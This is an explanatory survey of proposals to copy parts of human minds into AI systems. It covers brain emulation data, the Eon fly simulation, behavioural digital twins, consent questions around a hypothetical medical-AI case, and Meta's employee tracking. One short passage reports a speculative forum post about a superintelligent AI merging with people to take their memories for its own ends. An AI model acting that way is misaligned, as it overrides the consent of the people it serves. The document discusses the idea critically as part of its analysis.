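# Copying parts of human minds into AI systems: methods, risks and regulation

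## What has been proposed, and the questions to ask of any proposal

Copying part of a human mind into an AI system would mean recording how a particular person thinks, remembers or acts, isolating the desired part, and building it into a machine. The person who supplies the record is the source person, the part copied is the component, and the AI that receives it is the host system. A component might be a skill, a set of memories or a motive. Roboticists and futurists have described versions of the idea since the 1980s, but no laboratory has built such a system. A few of the steps exist separately, in crude form, and most of the writing about the rest is argument about hypothetical machines.

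### Brains, networks and copies

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons across junctions called synapses. When enough signals arrive close together, it fires a short electrical pulse. Much of what a person learns is stored in changes to the connections between neurons. A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and their connections.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a brain emulation as a computer model that matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A simulation, in the report's terms, gets the outputs right without necessarily working the same way inside. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary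 never mentions, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine how its writer's brain works. A behavioural copy, meaning a model of a person built from what they say, write and do, is a simulation in this sense, at least until someone shows that its inner workings match the person's.

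The host system is an AI model, and today's leading models are artificial neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic units. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. Training adjusts the weights, which store what the model has learned. They are kept in a file, so anyone with the file can duplicate a trained network exactly. A brain has no equivalent file. A connectome shows which neurons connect to which, but most existing ones lack the molecular detail that determines such things as the strength of a connection, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out. A laboratory that wants to move something from a person into an AI can therefore change the AI's weights freely but can barely read the person's brain.

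The proposals that matter here require both copying and merging, which are separate acts. Copying produces a second version of something in a mind, and some proposed methods destroy the original brain in the process. Merging joins a component to a host system, or two minds to each other, so that they work as one. Either could be done alone, for example by archiving a brain scan or by wiring two living brains together.

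### Moravec's selective mergings

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed the most influential early version of the idea. His article *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, begins with an operation on a conscious patient. A robot surgeon rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the patient's exposed brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and pick up the pulses passing among the neurons, and the surgeon writes a program that models that layer. The patient and surgeon compare the program's signals with the tissue's. The patient can also press a button that lets the program briefly override the tissue, to check that nothing feels different. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the substitution permanent, removes the dead layer and moves down to the next, until the skull is empty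 and the mind runs on a computer.

In Moravec's proposal, the mind is then a program that its owner can copy. Several copies could have different experiences and later pool their memories. To avoid confusion, each memory would be labelled with the body in which the event happened. He reasons that if two copies of one person can merge memories, so can two different people. In what he calls "selective mergings", a person would take on only some of another's memories, and people would share skills, attitudes and personalities the same way.

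Moravec also gives a reason why people would replace their own skills with other people's. Even an enlarged mind could not hold all of civilisation's knowledge, so its owner would have to choose what to keep, and somebody else's skills would often be better. He writes that the incentive to make the substitution "will be overwhelming". In the long run, people would mostly remember other people's experiences, and their own memories would turn up in other minds. Moravec thinks this is less strange than it sounds, since people already pick up skills and attitudes from each other, and sexual reproduction shuffles genes into temporary combinations.

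Moravec gives a detailed mechanism for the surgery but none for the selective merging. He does not explain how anyone would find one memory among the others and extract it, and component copying depends on that step. His numbers also look optimistic. Extrapolating from the retina, he put a whole human brain at 10 trillion computer instructions per second, while Zanichelli and colleagues put a mouse brain alone at roughly ten times that many arithmetic operations. The account offers little evidence that the technology can exist, and is best read as a description of what people might want if it did.

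Three years later, *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) described transfer in the opposite direction, from AIs into human minds. It imagines transferred human minds living in a computer network beside AIs that never had bodies. All of them must earn their memory space and computing time in a market, and the humans do badly. Moravec estimates that a brain's contents fit in less than 10^15 bits, but a person also needs a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane, and these take about a thousand times more. To economise, the humans first remove the simulated body, then gradually replace their innermost mental processes with programs bought from the AIs. No one forces them to do this, and each purchase makes sense to the buyer, but together the purchases leave little of the original mind. Moravec writes that the result "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

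### Joined minds and borrowed knowledge

Sotala and Valpola (2012) give a more careful definition in *Coalescing Minds*, where a "coalesced mind" is a hypothetical mind created by merging two or more previously separate minds. Artificial links connect the brains, which begin to communicate as if they were regions of one brain, and eventually any stored information that one mind can consciously access becomes accessible to the others. Coalescence comes in degrees, from exchanging information now and then to sharing thought processes as well as knowledge. In the paper's example, an economist coalesces with a physicist and notices a connection between the two fields that neither could have seen alone, because neither knew which part of the other's knowledge to ask about.

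They treat the copying of memories as a special case, in which one mind receives what another knows but keeps its own way of thinking. This is the nearest thing in their paper to building a component into a host system, and it assumes that memories can be copied without the desires that went with them. They suggest that copying only part of a mind might achieve this for both memories and skills, but they list whether it is possible at all among the unsolved problems at the end of the paper. If skills can be separated from values, a laboratory could in principle copy the skill alone; otherwise, every copied skill brings unwanted carry-over, meaning traits that nobody chose to copy.

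*Networking in the Mind Age*, which Alexander Chislenko wrote in response to Moravec, describes machines passing knowledge to other machines. In its first example, a household robot slips on a banana peel and sends the lesson to a shared knowledge processor, which combines it with other robots' experience and sends a general rule back to all of them. Further ahead, Chislenko expects "infomorphs", informational beings with no permanent body, who learn by copying what another knows or by using a teacher's knowledge as their own. People appear mainly as owners and customers, but a rule-writer could use one of the essay's ideas today. Participants would mark their knowledge in one of three ways: others may share it, the system may use it only to form generalisations, or it must stay in an encrypted archive.

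Sandberg, in *We, Borg*, asks how a group mind would get its members. (The title refers to the Borg of *Star Trek*, who absorb other species by force.) A person may join willingly, giving up some individuality for the benefits of membership; the group may absorb someone without their consent; or it may create members, for instance by copying existing ones. Sandberg doubts that conscripts would be worth having, because a member who kept their old personality would be disturbed and disruptive, and wiping the personality would suit only a group that had no interest in what the person knew. This practical argument against taking whole people by force is much weaker against taking components, because a copied skill may have no will with which to resist, and the person it came from may never find out.

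### Who does the taking

The proposals differ on who starts the process, which matters more to a regulator than the engineering does. The clearest example of an AI acquiring human minds for its own ends is *Closer to One* (amelia, 2025), a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong. It guesses that a superintelligent AI would find it useful to help people digitise their minds and then merge with them, because it would gain their memories and no longer depend on what they chose to tell it. The post offers no mechanism, and its author wants merging to be voluntary. In Sotala and Valpola's most extreme scenario, however, merged minds have come to share almost all shareable knowledge, "by trade or theft".

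In other proposals, people choose to merge with machines. In *The Merge*, a 2017 essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, describes a merger that has already begun with phones and social media feeds. It might proceed through electrodes in the brain or close friendship with a chatbot, and Altman thinks it is probably the best outcome available. This is a much looser sense of "merge", since being unable to put down a phone doesn't join a component to anything. A self-described speculative blog post, *Composable latent spaces BCIs modular minds* (Beren, 2023), is closer to the subject. Beren expects people to connect their brains to AI systems and download skills and knowledge, partly because unaided humans would otherwise lose out to the AIs they had built.

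In both Beren's and Moravec's accounts, the human mind is the host, so the person who chooses the change is also the person who changes. When a component of a human mind is instead copied into a company's AI, the choice and the benefit no longer belong to the same person, because the source person undergoes the recording while the company gets the skill.

Even the voluntary proposals leave people less choice than they suggest. Moravec calls the incentive for his buyers overwhelming, and Beren thinks merging is necessary for humanity to survive. Sotala and Valpola ask whether the law should restrict coalescence if it gives people such a large advantage in the labour market that everyone else must do the same.

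The Nation (2026) compared Altman's essay with a statement he posted in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) criticizes the technology industry for imagining a growing population of humans and machines, when real mergers would reduce the number of separate minds. That is a fair objection to Altman's picture of "one team", because the members of a team remain separate.

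### What exists

These writings are far ahead of working technology. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain only if it captures more than 90 per cent of the neurons at once. By that measure, nobody had recorded the whole brain of any organism, even a worm, at the level of single neurons by September 2025. The largest piece of human brain that researchers had mapped down to its synapses was about one cubic millimetre.

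Living brains have already been linked. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023), in *Merging Minds*, describe BrainNet, a 2019 experiment in which three people played a game like Tetris. Two of them could see the screen and decided whether to rotate the falling block. A computer read each decision from electrical activity at the scalp and sent it over the internet to the third player, who could not see where the block had to go. That player received each yes or no as magnetic stimulation of the visual part of the brain, then made the final decision, also through a brain interface. Lyreskog and colleagues distinguish weak links, in which people collaborate, from strong links, which would create a new joint entity. They suggest that present tools can connect minds but cannot create a collective one.

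Commercial money is also going into brain-computer interfaces, devices that carry signals between a brain and a machine. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced that the company would help fund Merge Labs, a start-up developing these interfaces, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity. The announcement describes no plan to copy anyone's mind, though the start-up's name could suggest one.

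Separable parts are already routine in AI systems. Beren points to hobbyists who download small add-on sets of weights for image-generating models, each trained for a particular effect, and blend several of them in chosen proportions. The blends mostly behave as expected. A component can therefore be joined to a host system when it began as software, but nobody has extracted such an add-on from a brain.

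### An invented case

In this hypothetical case, a laboratory wants to give its general medical AI the diagnostic judgement of 200 physicians whom colleagues admire for catching illnesses that others miss. The laboratory believes these physicians notice things they never write down, so each spends several sessions working through old cases while wearing a cap of sensors that records electrical activity at the scalp. Their hospitals, some in the United States and some in the European Union, also hand over ten years of work records: notes, test orders, referrals, and the diagnoses that later proved right or wrong.

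The engineers hope to derive a single component from these two sources, build it into the model and sell the result to other hospitals. They do not want the physicians' memories of particular patients, their loyalty to an employer or their habits at the end of a night shift. The patients in the records did not sign anything. The physicians signed a form that permits "research use" of their data but does not mention a commercial product or the copying of a skill.

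### What an assessor should ask

Six questions apply to this proposal and to any other of its kind.

1. What does the proposer record? Scalp recordings and case notes capture different things, and neither amounts to a copy of a brain. The answer limits what the proposer can honestly claim to have copied. It also shows who else is in the data, which here means ten years of patients.

2. What does the proposer take from the record, and what comes along with it? "Diagnostic judgement" is a name for something that the physicians do. Whether it corresponds to any separable thing in their heads is an open question, and the proposer should have to say what test would show that the component contains the judgement and leaves out the rest.

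3. How does the component join the host system? The laboratory might keep it as a module that the model consults, or as an add-on set of weights, or it might train the whole model on the recordings so that their influence spreads everywhere.

4. Who agreed, and to what? A signature on a research form is not obviously consent to the sale of one's skill. It matters too whether a physician could have refused without harm to their career. And some of what a source person knows is not theirs to give: Sotala and Valpola observe that a person might decline to merge in order to protect other people's secrets, and physicians hold a great many of those.

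5. Who controls the result? Chislenko's three markings show that an owner can permit one use and forbid another, but in his scheme the robots' owners hold that power. In the invented case the laboratory holds the model, the hospitals held the records, and the physicians hold a copy of a form.

6. Can anyone undo it? For group minds, Sandberg thinks the answer depends on how deeply a member has become integrated, and Sotala and Valpola wonder whether there is a stage after which minds cannot separate without serious damage. The same goes for components. Engineers can delete a module that stands apart from the rest of the model. If training has spread the physicians' influence through billions of weights, there is no one thing to delete, and a physician who withdraws after the model goes on sale would also need every hospital that bought it to give up its copy.

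## Recording a mind from the brain

Copying a brain requires recordings of its activity, a map of its wiring, and a working computer model that combines the two. Zanichelli and colleagues organize their survey of the field around these capabilities. Detailed wiring maps require a dead brain, so a laboratory that wants both a map and recordings from the same person has to finish recording before that person dies.

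### Recording activity

Some methods record brain activity without opening the skull. Electroencephalography (EEG), which the sensor cap in the invented case uses, times brain activity to the millisecond but locates its source poorly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain by tracking blood flow and oxygen, which follow neural activity slowly and indirectly. Neither method can pick out a single neuron, so Zanichelli and colleagues discuss both only briefly.

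Researchers have to get inside the skull to record single neurons. They can insert fine probes carrying electrodes, which time each pulse precisely but damage tissue and usually record at most a few thousand neurons. They can also use calcium imaging, in which they genetically alter neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. Calcium imaging has recorded about a million neurons at once in the mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer. However, the glow changes too slowly to separate individual pulses in many kinds of neuron, and recordings last only minutes or hours. Both methods also miss most of the brain's chemistry. Hundreds of signalling molecules change how neurons respond to each other, and sensors exist for only a small fraction of them.

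*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) compares current brain recordings with what recording a whole human brain would require. The best optical recordings sample a million cells about 20 times a second, which produces 20 million readings per second. Sampling all 86 billion neurons in a human brain 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion readings per second, nearly a million times as many.

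### Mapping the wiring

To map a brain down to its synapses, technicians fix the dead tissue chemically and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, which destroys the brain. They photograph every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. People then proofread the result, because the software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two together.

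Most connectomes lack molecular detail because electron microscopes capture little of it. In a newer method, expansion microscopy, researchers soak dead tissue in a polymer that swells it to as much as twenty times its size. Ordinary light microscopes can then resolve the synapses, and dyes can mark chosen proteins.

Even a complete wiring map may not be enough to predict how signals travel through a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring biologists first mapped in 1986. The experimenters used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring, because neurons also communicate by releasing molecules outside their synapses. If predictions from a map of 300 neurons can be wrong, a map of a person's brain would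 need a lot of checking.

### Making it run

In a running model, each neuron is an equation that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. The equation contains adjustable numbers, such as how quickly the neuron recovers after firing. Modellers set these by comparing the model with recordings, or guess where they have none. Schons argues that a lack of data holds the field back more than a lack of computing power. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as a worm has, but there is still no great model of a worm.

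A simulation can have as many neurons as a human brain without reproducing any person's actual wiring. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the human number, on 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports that they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the synapses it should have. The model simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed.

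Definitions of "emulation" also differ. The survey's online edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), sets a minimum of nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a diversity of cell types, and activity on the timescale of real neural pulses. This minimum does not include learning, so a company could meet it with an emulated brain that cannot form new memories. Schons's stricter list in the essay adds hormones and similar influences, some cells that are not neurons, and wiring that changes with activity, and he says no existing model has all of these.

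### Where each animal stands

The survey's threshold for a whole-brain recording is 90 per cent of neurons, raised to 95 per cent in the online edition. No recording of any animal has yet met it. The figures below come from Schons and from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Best single-neuron recording | Wiring map | Running model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about half, for minutes | about ten complete maps | simple crawling in a simulated body |
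| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | about 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch every pulse | whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished in 2025 | particular circuits, such as eye movement |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | tens of thousands of neurons | complete, for both sexes | feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about a million neurons | one cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | pieces of cortex |
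| Human | about 86 billion | tiny regions, in clinical settings | one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain | human-scale runs with guessed wiring |

The human entry for wiring is weaker than it looks, since people had fully proofread only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the sample. Small animals aren't always easier to record. The worm has far fewer neurons than the fish, but it wriggles, and researchers can record less than a third of its neurons when it crawls freely.

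Researchers at Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google have come closest to collecting a full set of data from one animal. After hundreds of failed attempts, they recorded 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva while it performed tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain. Schons puts the cost at more than $10 million since 2019.

### The simulated fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The Decoder covered it under the headline *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* (2026). The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest, and describes the work as combining parts that other scientists had already published.

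The brain is a 2024 model with about 140,000 simple neurons and 50 million connections, built from an adult fly's connectome. The body is a physics simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the program goes round a loop:

1. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. Activity spreads through the mapped connections.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body.
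4. Software controllers turn those readings into movement, which changes what the fly senses next.

The controllers, which engineers trained to imitate the movements of real flies, produce the steps, while the brain model can make the body turn or speed up. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but the team uses only a handful and manually set how strongly each affects the body. Visual signals also enter the brain model, but Eon calls them somewhat "decorative" because they barely influence what the fly does. Learning, hunger and hormonal changes are largely missing, so the simulated fly can't remember where it last found food.

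Eon gives no score for the embodied fly. The "95% accuracy" in its announcement, which Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reproduces, belongs to the earlier model, which had no body. According to Schons, the researchers behind that model had silenced most of its neurons to keep them from interfering with the feeding response. Philip Shiu, the earlier model's first author, also worked on the embodied fly and co-wrote the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. He owns shares in Eon, which the survey discloses, and this is relevant to anyone using the survey to judge the company.

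Much of the best criticism comes from Eon itself, which warns against reading the result as proof that wiring alone can recover a fly's full range of behaviour. *Trym Braathen's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows why the warning was needed. Braathen first wondered whether the fly could feel pain, since the company had "fully copied" its brain, but concluded after reading Eon's account that it did not seem to be a whole-brain emulation. Braathen is a lay reader, but the technical details support this conclusion. Eon has shown that a connectome-based model can steer a simulated body, which is a real step but much less than copying a fly.

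The Eon model leaves out the ventral nerve cord, roughly the fly's spinal cord. Berg, Beckett and colleagues have since published a map that includes it, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 fully proofread neurons across the brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the map as the product of a decade-long partnership. Modellers could use the map to replace some of Eon's trained controllers with mapped circuits, though they would still have to find out how strongly each connection acts.

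Another fly map, published in June 2026, challenges the idea that control of behaviour is centralised, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* (2026). Some of what a fly knows how to do may therefore be missing from any brain scan.

### Digital twins of human brains

Neuroscientists mostly use "digital twin" to mean a model that predicts measurements, rather than a copy. *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (Bai, 2025) describes one that predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to images. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the term to a model of how human brains respond to sights and sounds. *覆盖十六个国家十八岁至百岁参与者，近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes nearly 7,000 "digital twin brains" that an international team built from scans of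 6,986 people. Each twin has 90 regions, so one region stands for about a billion neurons. The team has not yet tested whether a twin can predict how the person it was built from changes over time.

Stanford University has a more ambitious project. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the project, announced on 2 November 2026, will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging collected over five years, or about 140 hours from each of roughly 100 people. Participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced, both in a powerful fMRI scanner and, separately, in a helmet that measures the brain's magnetic fields (magnetoencephalography, or MEG). Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, explains that the team wants both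 because the scanner is good at locating brain activity but bad at timing it, and the helmet is the reverse.

The boldest part of the plan is the super-resolution hypothesis in Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026). It proposes that a model required to match both kinds of recording and the person's behaviour will capture finer detail than either instrument provides, rivalling recordings from inside the skull. Nobody has tested this, and there is reason to doubt it. The scanner resolves millimetres, but the one cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have mapped held about 16,000 neurons, and many different firing patterns among them could give the same reading. The model would have to infer the actual pattern from regularities it learned elsewhere, and only recordings from inside human brains could show whether the inference was correct.

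The Transmitter says that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and scientifically useful. The project had not begun recruiting as of 11 November, when Chan reported that the team was still waiting for approval from the university's ethics board. The team plans to test its model on conditions left out of training and against simpler models, which is more testing than Eon has reported for its fly.

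### What a human map would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping a mouse brain. Schons gives its figures as $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, with up to 17 years of work. A human brain has 86 billion neurons to the mouse's 70 million, or about 1,229 times as many. Multiplying everything by that number gives:

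- imaging: $246 billion to $369 billion
- proofreading: $8.6 trillion to $25.8 trillion
- total: about $9 trillion to $26 trillion

This is crude, and its errors do not all run in the same direction. Imaging cost depends on the volume of tissue, not the number of neurons. The online edition of the survey puts a mouse brain at 420 to 460 cubic millimetres and a human brain at 1 million to 1.5 million, a ratio of roughly 2,200 to 3,600. Scaling by volume raises the imaging cost to between $430 billion and $1.1 trillion. The volume ratio also means that each human neuron comes with two or three times as much tissue as a mouse neuron, and bigger neurons take longer to check. Schons says a proofreader needs 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron.

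But proofreading makes up nearly all of the total cost, and its price has fallen furthest. PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing tool from Google Research, cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. At that rate, proofreading would cost $90 million to $260 million for a mouse brain and $110 billion to $320 billion for a human one. Expansion microscopy should also make imaging cheaper. Schons now estimates that a first mouse map would cost from $100 million to the low hundreds of millions, and a first human map about $100 billion, with later human maps costing tens of billions because the microscopes would already be paid for.

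A post on LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, reaches the same order of magnitude by scaling the volume of tissue, and estimates that the scanning would take about 190,000 microscope-years. Finishing in ten years would require 19,000 microscopes, which would be hard to hide if regulators ever wanted to control scanning equipment. The newer estimates are lower by a factor of roughly a hundred or more, but they are extrapolations, since nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain at this resolution.

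The $100 billion would pay only for a map of the wiring. Schons guesses that a first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s. That is less than he allows for the map alone at today's prices, so he must expect prices to fall further. He acknowledges that the cost could be ten times higher and the date 20 to 50 years out, which makes it uncertain whether emulation could arrive in time to affect the risks from AI. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because they will combine data from many brains and preserve nobody's memories or personality. A laboratory could not use such a model to obtain a particular physician's judgement.

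### Telling a map from a working copy

A map describes a brain at one moment, but a working copy must also respond to new input as the original would have. In the simplest test, developers build the model without some of the recordings, then check whether it predicts them better than a much simpler model does. Intervention tests are harder to pass by luck. If silencing a group of neurons stops an animal from grooming, silencing the same group in the model should have the same effect. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests of this sort, along with tests of behaviour, and say the field has no agreed standard for them.

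An assessor of a demonstration like Eon's should also check whether the fly still finds its food when the connections are shuffled at random. If it does, the controllers are producing the behavior, rather than the specific wiring. Eon's account includes no such comparison. The assessor should test the copy over time as well, because a copy that behaves identically on its first day and its hundredth has not captured how the original learns.

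A copy of a particular person must also resemble that person more closely than it resembles anyone else. Even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses. Destructive scanning removes the original, so developers can only compare the copy with whatever they recorded beforehand. Carboncopies, a group that works on brain emulation, offers a partial solution. It generates artificial brains whose every detail is known, so researchers can check whether their methods reconstruct those brains correctly. A correct reconstruction would be encouraging, but an artificial brain contains only the complications its designers thought to include.

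### What the laboratory could record from the physicians

The laboratory cannot map the synaptic wiring of the 200 physicians' brains, because this cannot be done in living people. It also cannot record their individual neurons at a useful scale. Recording even a tiny region would require brain surgery on healthy people, and nobody knows which region holds diagnostic judgement, or whether any single region does.

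The laboratory can record EEG. It could add fMRI and MEG, but the physicians would have to travel. The helmet described in Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *A brain-imaging ‘Goldilocks’* (2026) sits in a magnetically shielded room that weighs 13,000 pounds. Recording time is also limited. If each physician gave five two-hour sessions, the laboratory would have 2,000 hours in total, a seventh of what Stanford plans to collect. It would have only ten hours from each person, while Stanford wants 140.

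With luck, the laboratory might use those hours to train a model that predicts a physician's brain signals from the case on the screen. The model might even show that a detail in a scan or blood test caught the physician's attention before they mentioned it, which would help because the laboratory is looking for things the physicians never write down. But the recording would not show how the physician interpreted the detail or why it changed the diagnosis. The laboratory has to learn that from what the physicians said and did, and most of that evidence is in the ten years of work records.

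## Copying a person from behaviour and work records

A behavioural copy requires a language model, which is an AI system trained to predict and write text, and records of what the person has said, written or done, but no scanner. Developers build such copies in three main ways, which differ in where the information about the person is stored.

The simplest method puts information about the person into the model's context, the text that a model reads before it answers. A developer pastes in an interview transcript or a set of records, tells the model to imitate the person, and asks a question. The model's weights don't change, so deleting the text deletes the copy.

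In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on examples that pair a situation with what a person did in it, until the model's output resembles the recorded behaviour. Developers often freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added weights. Either way, what the model has learned about the person is stored in weights that nobody can read or correct line by line.

The third way is to write the person's methods in a file for an AI agent, a language model that can also take actions such as opening documents. Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, describes these "agent skills" as reusable procedural knowledge that an agent loads when needed. Anthropic introduced the format, and several companies' tools now support it. According to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), a skill contains a name and description, instructions, resources such as templates and examples,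 and sometimes small programs. The agent picks a skill by its description, reads the instructions to check that they fit the task, then follows them. People can read the file too, so they can change a single rule.

### Interviewing a thousand people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of the first method. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American attitudes, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. They repeated the survey, test and games two weeks later.

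For each participant, the researchers gave a model the interview transcript, some of the survey answers, or both, and held back the answers they wanted it to predict. The study first appeared in 2024, and the researchers have since revised it using Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. A model given only a participant's demographic details chose the same survey answer as that participant 60.4 per cent of the time. This rose to 69.4 per cent with the interview, and to 72.8 per cent with both the interview and survey answers.

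Most of this gain required little material. When the researchers removed a random 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1 per cent. Reducing the interviews to bullet points, which removes the person's way of speaking, lowered it to 68.7 per cent.

In the economic games, however, where people divide money or decide whether to trust a stranger with it, the interviews and surveys did not improve predictions at all. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic details alone, 0.29 with all the data, and 0.28 from guessing the average choice for every participant. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what people value without showing how they act when something is at stake. This matters for any plan to copy a skill by asking experts about it.

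### How to read a normalised score

People don't always repeat their own answers. In this study they matched their earlier survey answers 79.5 per cent of the time, so it would be unfair to mark a copy against 100 per cent. Researchers therefore often report a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = (copy's agreement with the person) ÷ (person's agreement with themselves on a retest)

For the copy with both interview and survey answers, this is 72.8 ÷ 79.5, or about 92 per cent. The 2024 version of the study became famous for a figure of 85 per cent, which was calculated the same way and is easy to misread as "85 per cent of a person".

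A method that uses no information about the individual also scores well. Giving every participant the most common answer to each question is right 59.3 per cent of the time, which normalises to 75 per cent. The last column below therefore takes that score as zero and shows how much of the gap between it and the person's own retest score each method closes.

| Method | Raw agreement | Normalised | Distance covered |
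|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with both | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

By this measure, the interview copy gets halfway, which is still impressive for two hours of talk. The researchers trained the fine-tuned model in the table on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict, but a developer who wants to predict something new will not have such answers.

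Normalising also makes copies of inconsistent people look better than they are. If someone gives the same answer only 60 per cent of the time when asked again, a copy that matches them 57 per cent of the time scores 95 per cent. Some of the agreement comes from looking up answers in the interview. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one question in ten and evidence for inferring the answers to another four in ten. In one of their examples, a participant mentions being enrolled in school, and the model infers that they probably have no boss.

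Questionnaires are also limited in what they can test. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI personality clones, calls the 85 per cent figure the strongest evidence available of fidelity to a particular person, but notes that this evidence is narrow. Nobody tested whether the copies could convince the person's family in conversation, or whether they would still match the person years later.

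### Twins facing new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used existing digital twins of about 2,000 Americans, each built by putting a person's answers to more than 500 questions into a model's context. An earlier study had measured the twins' normalised accuracy at 88 per cent. The team invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, and put the same questions to the twins.

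They scored closeness rather than exact matches. If a person answers 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of six and scores 0.833. On this measure:

- twins with all 500 answers scored 0.748
- models with 14 demographic facts scored 0.746
- models with no information about the person scored 0.734
- random answers scored 0.629

The 500 answers improved the result by 1.4 points over knowing nothing, but not significantly over the demographic facts. The twins did a little better at telling people apart. Peng and colleagues checked, for each question, whether people who gave higher answers had twins who also gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20, where 1 would be perfect, against 0.145 with demographics alone. They compare the 0.20 to the correlation between height and intelligence.

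I doubt that this contradicts the interview study. Park and colleagues repeated some of these checks and found the same failure in models given only demographic details, which agreed with a generic simulation more often than with the person. Copies given interviews and surveys agreed with their own person 73 per cent of the time and with the generic simulation 64 per cent. The revision used a newer model and tested attitudes that interviews and surveys tend to bring out, whereas the twins faced deliberately unfamiliar material. Neither study shows how much each difference matters. The safest reading is that a copy works best on questions close to the evidence it was built from, and that a developer who wants to use it for other questions needs to test it on those.

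A newer evaluation, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), tested whether models can use a person's writing to answer personality questionnaires as that person would. It found that many models stayed close to the population average or to their own default predictions, so low average error is not evidence of an individual copy. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits. A copy that stays near the average will be least accurate for unusual people, whom a laboratory is most likely to want to copy.

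### Copying at work

In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its American employees' computers that recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in a list of work applications. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, quotes a company spokesperson as saying that its models "need real examples" of people using computers, such as navigating dropdown menus. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, sought ordinary skills that all office workers share. But Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, wrote in an internal memo that he expected agents to eventually "primarily do the work", leaving staff to supervise and improve them. Meta was preparing to cut up to a fifth of its workforce at the time.

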